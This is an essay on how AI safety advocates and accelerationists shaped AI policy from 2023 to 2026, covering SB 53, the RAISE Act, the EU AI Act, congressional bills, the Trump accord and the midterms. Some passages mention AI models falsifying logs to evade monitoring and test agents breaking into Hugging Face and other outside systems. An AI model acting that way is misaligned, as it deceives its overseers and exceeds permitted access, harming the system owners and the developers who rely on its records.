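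Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office. Its threshold of 10²⁶ survived because state legislators copied it into their own bills. The Commerce Department also kept the American AI Safety Institute, which it had founded alongside the order and where Christiano had become head of safety in 2024. In June 2025 the department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The main bills before Congress would give CAISI, or a similar office in the same department, far more power than Biden did.

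### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In California, outside groups can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means they helped write it. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down. The state could have sued a developer whose carelessness led to mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Anthropic gave it qualified support after Wiener weakened it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it judged models by cost and size regardless of how people used them.

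The veto of SB 1047 changed what the movement asked for. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills moved from liability towards transparency, partly because of the fight over that bill. Newsom had appointed a group of academics who recommended more disclosure. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed that advice. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto, and it has been in force since 1 January 2026.

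Suppose a company with revenue of $2 billion trains a model above the threshold. Under SB 53:

1. It publishes a plan that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes control.
2. Before it releases the model, it reports what those tests found.
3. If the model later falsifies its logs to evade monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, the company has 15 days to tell the state's emergency office.
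4. If the company breaks these rules, the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, or one two-thousandth of the company's revenue.

Nobody can use SB 53 to keep a model off the market. In Hall's terms, California kept SB 1047's goal but chose a weaker instrument.

The third step is the best documentary evidence of the movement's influence on any statute. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws count a model's use of deception against its developer's controls as a safety incident. Researchers in the movement had written about that possibility for years, when hardly anyone else was asking legislators to cover it. As a rough comparison, Colorado's broad 2024 AI law, which did not have a safety group as its main sponsor, dealt with discrimination in jobs, housing and loans.

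New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that made it less strict and brought it close to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in New York's financial regulator will oversee them. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

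Both laws were easier to pass because AI companies had already begun to publish safety plans voluntarily. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an "emerging consensus" around such plans. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, released the first prominent one in September 2023, drawing on ideas from Christiano's centre. The movement therefore influenced some companies before it influenced the law, and the law required little change from those companies.

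### Europe's duties for the largest models

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, with rules that depended on how a system was used. The proposal set strict duties for programs that sorted job applications, for example, but barely mentioned general models that could write poems or computer code. The Future of Life Institute, a safety group, lobbied to include them. Governments had begun drafting rules for general models before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but its popularity made the issue urgent.

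The final law, from 2024, sets special duties for developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the law gave the Commission power, starting in August 2026, to fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue for breaking them.

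The movement probably affected the details more than the decision to regulate. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the binding rules for general models with voluntary codes, but the European Parliament refused, and it had its own reasons to want strong rules. The code of practice that explains how to comply reflects the movement's concerns more closely. It lists "loss of control" among four risks that every developer has to assess, along with weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who had signed the extinction statement, chaired one of the groups that drafted it.

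### Three proposals in Congress

In the summer of 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a long draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have written CAISI into law, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed its preemption of state laws, ArcaMax reported. On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act.

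By December there were three serious proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sponsors | Two House Democrats and a Republican | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Trahan, without Obernolte |
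| Who tests models | Government staff inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main control | Models must meet government safety standards | No release without approval | No binding federal safety standards |
| Liability | Developers pay for unintended actions against third parties | Not a main feature | Not a main feature |

The SAFE AI Act is the closest to the movement's thinking. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require people to oversee the work. Hashim and colleagues, who favour strict rules, point out that this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The idea behind the act goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who suggested in the 1960s that a machine able to improve itself could set off an "intelligence explosion". MIRI and others kept that idea in circulation for decades before any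 legislator took it up, which fits Kingdon's account of slow "softening up".

The independent testers have a different origin. Fathom, a non-profit, has campaigned for a market in private verifiers. According to Capitol Releases, its chief executive praised the FRONTIER Act for including such a market. Some people in the movement dislike the idea because companies might choose the most lenient verifier.

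None of the three is law, and the SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in September that eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

### Break-ins and company interests

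Washington's attitude toward AI risk changed a great deal in 2026, though the movement's arguments changed little. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the shift to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. For months before that, Trump officials had dismissed national security risks from AI. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic, Meta and Google then disclosed that their own models had entered outside systems during tests. By mid-September, Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had all called for slower development.

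On 29 September Trump and leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord. Each company promised "robust internal controls", an "independent external auditor" and a board committee to read the auditors' findings (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). In October a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to report incidents. In December it gave them until the 31st to hire auditors. Control standards and board reviews are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

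The movement had wanted outside audits for years, but the accord's wording may have come from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which any corporate lawyer could have adapted. Since 2002 the Act has required American public companies to have internal financial controls, an outside auditor and an audit committee on the board. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also lists protection against AI systems getting into computers they were not meant to reach, which looks like a direct response to the break-ins.

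The companies had their own reasons to sign. Voluntary rules are less burdensome than a statute, and a promise to behave well might help with voters angry about new data centres. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord says only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time.

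The accord probably would not have happened without the break-ins, since the administration had spent most of the previous year resisting such rules. Without the movement, officials would still have had to respond to the break-ins, perhaps with ordinary cybersecurity rules. The movement had tests, trained evaluators and draft bills ready, so its influence is easier to see in the three proposals than in the accord. The companies' behaviour was not wholly independent of the movement either, because Anthropic's warnings came partly from people who had spent years in its circles.

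### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

The administration's campaign began in the week of 14 September, after the AI executives called for a slowdown. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, a senior official in the department, called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian", and Trump said of an AI takeover that "the whole thing is a hoax".

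A memo by one of Trump's political advisers then circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained it and reported on it in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "shrimp over families", a reference to the movement's work on animal welfare, and named Amodei as one of the people who had built the network. Some Democrats and technology investors were just as scathing about effective altruists.

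The campaign does not seem to have calmed the public. Forlini cites a *Politico* poll in which 63 per cent of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and reports that anti-AI sentiment appeared to have grown since the campaign began. One poll cannot measure a change, and news of the break-ins would have worried people regardless of what the Pentagon posted. Peter Singer, a philosopher who helped inspire effective altruism, pointed to a finding in *The Economist* that most people familiar with the movement's principles support them (Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*), but this leaves out people who first heard of the movement from its opponents.

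Pressure in Congress also continued. On 15 September, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were demanding a vote on their AI safety bill. Two weeks later, Trump signed the accord. The three December proposals are stronger than the bills that came before the campaign.

No bill has passed, which is the best argument that the campaign against effective altruism worked. However, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that senators already thought none of the AI bills was likely to advance. The campaign may have made effective altruism a more awkward label, although Anthropic's leaders were distancing themselves from it in 2025. Canada's government banned Technocracy Inc. in 1940, whereas the campaign against effective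 altruism has so far produced slogans and a memo, but no known law or order against the movement.

### Too close to the companies?

*Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. The movement does have personal ties to these companies. According to Byline Times, when Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI its $30 million, Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a home with Open Philanthropy's director, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. In 2025, two years after founding the institute, Sunak took a paid post as a senior adviser to Anthropic, but this is poor evidence about his motives for founding it.

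Gyauch-Lewis (2026) makes a broader criticism from the left in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, arguing that the technology elite embraced effective altruism because it justified their wealth. AlgorithmWatch, a European campaign group, takes long-term risks seriously but says that effective altruism and longtermism receive "outsized resources" because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions.

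People in the movement reply that outsiders could not have learned how these systems fail, and that a company with no safety staff would be worse. The movement's policy record offers some evidence for each side. OpenAI, Google and Meta fought SB 1047, which makes it hard to see the movement as serving the industry. But the bill they defeated would have exposed them to large lawsuits, and its replacement mostly required what the leading companies were already doing.

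The European AI Act and Biden's order both devoted far more text to present harms, like biased software and surveillance, than to catastrophe. The laws themselves therefore give little support to another complaint, that talk of extinction distracts governments from those harms.

### The TESCREAL thesis

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, offer the broadest criticism. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping schools of thought, which are transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, the first four aim to remake or surpass humanity through technology, and the other three supply methods and moral arguments that can support that project. In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres argue that these ideas drive the race to build machines with general intelligence, and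 that they descend from twentieth-century eugenics, which also aimed to perfect the species. They argue that engineers should build systems for defined tasks, because nobody can test a machine that is supposed to do everything.

Maréchal's *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (2026) builds on the thesis to describe an "AI cult" whose billionaire believers expect to upload their minds and merge with machines. She argues that officials ignore these beliefs because they sound too strange to discuss.

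The thesis explains some things well. People who feared superintelligent AI helped fund OpenAI, and like its founders, they believed such a machine was possible and would matter more than almost anything else. The thesis is weaker as a guide to policy. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, who defend left-wing transhumanism, objected that an earlier version read like a conspiracy theory and grouped together people with opposed politics. MIRI wants a worldwide halt, while Andreessen, whose manifesto draws on the same futurist tradition, treats regulation as an enemy.

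Many supporters of the new rules also have no connection to the seven schools. Hawley and Blumenthal objected when AI systems broke into companies, and their objection did not depend on a theory of posthuman life. SB 53 does not address uploaded minds. The value of its rule on deceptive models depends on whether models deceive their developers and whether the state could do anything useful with a report, not on where the idea came from.

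## What have accelerationists and their allies won?

Accelerationists and their allies got most of what they wanted from the White House in 2025, but much less from Congress, the states and the voters. President Trump told agencies to undo Biden's AI policies and published a plan to speed up development. But the Senate voted 99 to 1 against blocking state AI laws, and by December 2026 Congress had still not preempted them. In the 2026 midterm elections, the movement's richest political network lost the competitive race on which it had spent the most. Even the victories are hard to credit to accelerationist beliefs, because investors, AI companies and Republican officials wanted most of the same decisions for their own reasons.

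### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

Marc Andreessen co-founded Netscape, an early web browser company, and later the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He reasons that economies can grow only through more people, more natural resources or better technology. Since rich countries are losing population and resources are limited, he concludes that lasting growth has to come from technology. In his account, markets reward inventors for making things cheaper, which leaves people with money to spend on new goods and so encourages more invention. He thinks that with enough intelligence and energy, physical goods could become as cheap as pencils and the world could support 50 billion people.

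Andreessen rejects the Technocrats' prediction that machines would cause permanent unemployment, saying that comparative advantage guarantees high employment in a free market, however good the technology. Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or make 100 drawings with a dollar's worth of computing, while a person can write one report or make five drawings in a day. The AI is better at both, but it gives up a whole report for each drawing it makes, while the person gives up only a fifth of one, so it makes sense for the person to draw. But comparative advantage guarantees only that people can do something useful, not that they can live on what it pays. If companies can buy as much computing as they like at that price, nobody will pay more than a cent for a drawing, and the person will earn five cents a day.

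Andreessen argues that slowing AI down would lead to deaths, and he calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He leaves out the lives that a delay might save by making a disaster less likely, which effective altruists stress. If AI medicine would save 100,000 lives a year, a year's delay would lose those lives. But if the extra year of testing lowered the chance of a disaster that killed 8 billion people by one in 10,000, it would save 800,000 lives on average. If it lowered the chance by only one in a million, it would save 8,000 on average, and the delay would be a mistake.

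Andreessen denies that techno-optimism is a political or utopian philosophy. Meyer (2023) rejected both claims the day after the manifesto appeared, in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. Meyer is clearly right about the politics, since the manifesto lists central planning, "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the things its supporters oppose. The charge of utopianism is more debatable. Andreessen says people are flawed and change comes gradually, but he also says more technology can solve any material problem.

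### What Andreessen took from Marinetti

The manifesto ends with 56 "patron saints", including the Italian Futurist Marinetti. It also adapts a passage from his 1909 manifesto without naming it. Marinetti wrote that beauty exists only in struggle and that poetry must be a violent attack on unknown forces. Andreessen keeps nearly all of this but changes "poetry" to "technology".

Andreessen borrowed Marinetti's style but not most of his politics. Marinetti glorified war, while Andreessen defends markets partly because they give people something better to do than raise armies. Marinetti's party was willing to let technicians govern, but Andreessen attacks unaccountable experts for "playing God with everyone else's lives", so he opposes technocracy, at least in his stated views.

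Andreessen is closer to the cyberlibertarians. His "patron saints" include George Gilder, who co-wrote the 1994 "Magna Carta", and Louis Rossetto, who co-founded *Wired*. Like them, he believes that private owners will spread the benefits of a new technology if governments do not interfere.

Two other people on the list hold stranger views. Nick Land, a British philosopher, welcomed the prospect of capitalism and machines escaping human control. @BasedBeffJezos is the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who helped start "effective accelerationism", whose name is a parody of effective altruism. Some of its followers would accept machines replacing humanity, whereas Andreessen insists that "All the machines work for us."

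### Believers, investors and officials

People can want fewer AI rules without holding accelerationist beliefs. Andreessen Horowitz owns shares in AI companies, and those shares might be worth more under light regulation. When Marc Andreessen endorsed Trump in 2024, one reason he gave was Biden's proposal to tax very rich people on gains from investments they had not yet sold. OpenAI, whose leaders had signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, asked the White House in March 2025 for relief from state AI laws.

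Trump's officials talked mostly about China and jobs. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and he promised policies that favoured American workers. Some officials came from the accelerationists' circle. Sriram Krishnan left Andreessen Horowitz and became a White House adviser on AI, working with David Sacks, another technology investor. Their appointments show the investors had access, but Trump had promised to cancel Biden's AI order long before he hired them.

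Elon Musk does not fit the movement well, though people often count him as a member. He supported California's SB 1047, the safety bill that Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against, and in 2023 he signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

### How the industry described AI to senators

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied how the industry presented AI to legislators before Trump returned to office. She read the testimony from six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, about 15 hours in all, and grouped the statements by theme. Three ideas kept coming up in the industry's testimony, and senators repeated them:

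1. AI will bring enormous benefits. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that it might one day help cure cancer, and added that current systems couldn't. At the next hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among its "enormously productive uses".
2. Nobody can stop AI. Blumenthal said of calls for a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen."
3. American AI carries American values. The head of a company that detects faked media warned senators against copying China's rules, and Senator Chris Coons wanted AI that strengthened open markets and democracy.

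The cancer example supports Leach's argument well, because the senator spoke after the executive and left out the executive's caveat. Another of her examples is weaker, because the senator spoke first. Leach quotes an Nvidia executive saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle and then says Senator Cory Booker used the same metaphor, but Booker used it at the first hearing, in May 2023, and the executive at the third, that September.

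Leach also says witnesses "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry. She gives the total as 21 in one place and 16 in another, with ten from industry. If 21 is correct, the industry supplied just under half.

The same language can support very different policies. Altman used the first hearing to suggest a federal agency that would license the most powerful models, and Blumenthal proposed a licensing system with Senator Josh Hawley that September. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) found similar claims of inevitability in essays by Altman and by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, whose companies have backed opposite sides on regulation. Barkett notes that close reading cannot show whether a text persuaded anyone. Leach's method has the same limit, so her study is better evidence of what senators heard than of why they voted as they did.

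### Trump's order and the AI Action Plan

Trump signed his own order on 23 January 2025, three days after revoking Biden's. It directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend or rescind anything that hindered American dominance in AI. It also gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan.

The accelerationists wanted Biden's executive order on AI revoked, but Trump would probably have revoked it without them. New presidents often revoke the other party's orders. In December 2023, seven months before Andreessen endorsed him, Trump promised to cancel Biden's, and the 2024 Republican platform repeated the promise.

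The AI Action Plan of July 2025 drew on about 10,000 public comments and contained more than 90 recommendations. It called for faster permits for data centres and power lines, and for a review of past Federal Trade Commission investigations that might burden AI companies. It also directed agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding. Trump signed three orders the same day, on data-centre permits, exports of American AI, and "woke AI".

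The investors' influence is clearest in the plan's support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for these models because they help start-ups compete with the largest companies, while some Republicans worried that China would copy them. But Biden's Commerce Department had already advised in 2024 against restricting open models, so the plan moved the government from tolerating them to promoting them.

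Other parts of the plan did not come from accelerationists. It called for the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, to examine powerful models for national security risks, and it supported research into how models work and how to control them. The order on "woke AI" made political neutrality a condition of selling language models to the government, which is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's hatred of "speech control". In Hall's terms, the plan greatly changed the instruments of policy but changed its goals less than the plan's language suggested, since Biden had also wanted the United States to lead in AI.

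### The fight over state laws

The accelerationists' clearest demand of Congress was preemption of state AI laws. They argued that a start-up could not follow fifty sets of rules, and that a few large states could set policy for the whole country. Opponents replied that Congress had passed almost no AI rules of its own, so preemption would remove state laws without replacing them.

In May 2025 the House passed Trump's budget bill by one vote. The bill included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state laws aimed at AI. Senate rules for budget bills exclude provisions that have little to do with money, so Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, tied the moratorium to federal broadband funds. A state that wanted the money would have to suspend its AI laws.

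Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected to the moratorium. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for such laws, but she withdrew her support when child-safety groups and others told her the exceptions were too weak. On 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, because the deal had already collapsed and Cruz voted for removal. The vote was still a clear defeat, and an attempt to put preemption into the annual defence bill failed that December.

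Supporters of the AI moratorium had pointed to the internet policies of the 1990s, including the 1997 Framework and the ban on new internet access taxes. But the tax ban was much narrower than the moratorium, which would have covered matters from fake pornography to hiring software and so gave far more people a reason to fight it.

On 11 December 2025 Trump tried to get by executive order what Congress had refused him. The order worked in several ways:

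1. The Justice Department would set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, for example by arguing that they interfered with trade between states.
2. The Commerce Department would list the laws it considered too burdensome, and states with such laws could lose some broadband money.
3. Federal regulators would consider national standards that might override state rules.
4. Trump's advisers would draft a preemption law for Congress, which would spare state laws on child safety and some other subjects.

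An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. That takes a federal law, a valid federal regulation, or a court ruling that the state law is unconstitutional. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act just over a week after Trump's order, and California's SB 53 took effect on schedule in January. The order may still have made some legislators more cautious, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the companies' own lobbying.

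The draft Great American AI Act revived the proposal to preempt state AI laws in the summer of 2026. By December preemption was less likely to pass, since none of the three serious proposals in Congress would override stronger state laws. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress in November, so from January any preemption law will need their support.

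### The 2026 midterms

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in 2026. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wanted light regulation and one national rulebook, while Public First wanted stronger safeguards. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, lists Leading the Future's main donors as Andreessen and Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, who gave another $25 million. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's non-profit arm.

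The industry's side spent less on candidates. Using federal filings up to 6 November, Gage counted $27.9 million from pro-industry committees and $44.4 million from their opponents, the safety groups and the "AI populists", whose main objection is to who controls AI. Other counts are fairly close. Rouhandeh (2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*) put pro-AI spending at over $29 million by late October, including $18.5 million for Republicans. A tracker run by the writer Molly White showed a total of $79 million across all sides. The totals probably differ because each count classifies the committees differently.

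The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost. Leading the Future had shown that politicians who write AI safety laws could face heavy opposition spending, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

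Leading the Future spent about $10 million more in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Gage says that it lost all three of the competitive races it entered, which needs some correction:

- In South Carolina, Senator Darline Graham, a Republican, lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Every count agrees on the result, but estimates of the money behind Graham run from $3.2 million in federal filings to $4.8 million in press reports.
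- In Montana, the network's Republican arm spent $590,428 on Aaron Flint. The race was too close to call on 4 November, and Gage, relying on the Associated Press and other reports, had him losing two days later.
- In North Carolina, Laurie Buckhout lost to the Democrat Don Davis. But White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, records the network's $509,000 as spending in Buckhout's primary, which she won.

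Gage also lists a win for Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat, separately from the safe seats. If his race was competitive, the network did not lose every competitive race. The safest conclusion is that it lost the competitive race it spent the most on and gained little from the others.

A super PAC can hide such results by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main network, claimed victory in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive races.

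The opponents' record is also weaker than it looks. Gage reports that the AI populists' committees went "11 for 11" against the candidates they targeted. That count includes Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because two committees opposed him, so only ten candidates lost, nine of them Republicans.

Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so most Republicans in close races would have been in trouble even if AI groups had spent nothing. The best evidence is the record of Public First, which backed candidates of both parties who favoured AI safeguards. Its Democrats won, while its Republicans mostly lost. Crypto PACs did badly too, in what Grigera Naón (2026) called "a sweeping win for Democrats" in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*.

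Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by then had records as AI "boosters". The article would be stronger evidence if it also gave the share of boosters among the Republicans who kept their seats. If that share was also about 87 per cent, supporting AI made no difference.

The local ballots on data centres are harder to attribute to a Democratic wave, since voters were deciding on a policy rather than a party. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 measures, according to Stan. Opponents probably chose places where they expected to win, and people can object to a noisy building nearby without wanting limits on AI models. But accelerationists need those buildings. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million and told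 reporters it was looking ahead to 2028.

### Did Musk revive his grandfather's Technocracy?

Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) on his first day back in office, and Musk led it until the end of May 2025. It was a temporary White House organisation, since only Congress can create a real department. Andreessen helped recruit its staff.

The historian Jill Lepore argued in the *New York Times* that April that Musk's ideas for government were old and had failed before. She traced them partly to Technocracy Inc. and Musk's grandfather, Joshua Haldeman. Like Musk, the technocrats wanted to merge overlapping agencies and thought that engineers understood the country better than politicians did. Musk wrote in 2019 that he wanted to build a "Martian Technocracy".

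The two programmes have little else in common:

| | Technocracy Inc. | DOGE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money | Abolish it and issue energy certificates | Keep it, and measure success in dollars saved |
| Private business | Engineers take over production from owners | Owners stay, with fewer regulations |
| Role of the state | Run the whole continent's economy | Cut staff, grants and contracts |
| Incomes | Equal shares for every adult | No plan to equalise them |
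| Elections | Abolish them | Work for an elected president |
| Central records | Record every purchase | Combine data held by different agencies |

The last row is the closest match, though the Technocrats wanted the records to plan production and DOGE said it was looking for fraud and waste. DOGE also behaved like a technocracy when its unelected engineers helped stop spending that Congress had approved. But they could do so only because Trump let them, and he could dismiss them.

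The family connection is weak evidence. Haldeman left Technocracy in the early 1940s and became a leader of the Social Credit Party, which wanted to give people more money, whereas Technocracy wanted to abolish it. He died in 1974, when Musk was two. Musk also had much more recent models, including his own deep cuts at Twitter in 2022 and conservative think tanks' plans for Trump's second term.

DOGE fell far short of its targets. Musk had talked during the campaign of cutting at least $2 trillion from yearly spending. By October 2025 DOGE's website claimed savings of $214 billion, but many of those savings were not real. If an agency had a contract that let it spend up to $100 million, expected to spend $30 million, and had spent $20 million when DOGE canceled it, DOGE could claim the unused $80 million, though the government would save at most $10 million. *Politico* examined $32.7 billion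 of claimed contract savings in August 2025 and could verify about $1.4 billion.

Federal spending rose from about $6.75 trillion in the 2024 financial year to about $7 trillion in 2025, according to the Treasury. Federal employment, by contrast, fell by about 330,000, or 11 per cent, between October 2024 and early 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics found. Many of those who left took an offer to resign with several months' pay. But civilian pay is only about a twentieth of federal spending, so cutting it by 11 per cent saves roughly half of one per cent of the budget.

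The most lasting result may be the end of the US Agency for International Development, which ran most American foreign aid. DOGE began dismantling it within weeks, and the State Department took over what was left in July 2025. That month Congress cancelled about $9 billion of spending on foreign aid and public broadcasting. These were the main cuts from DOGE's campaign that Congress wrote into law. Trump had tried to reduce foreign aid in his first term and would probably have reduced it without Musk, but perhaps not so fast or by closing the whole agency. DOGE was supposed to last until July 2026, but in November 2025 the head of the government's personnel office said that it no longer existed as a central organisation.
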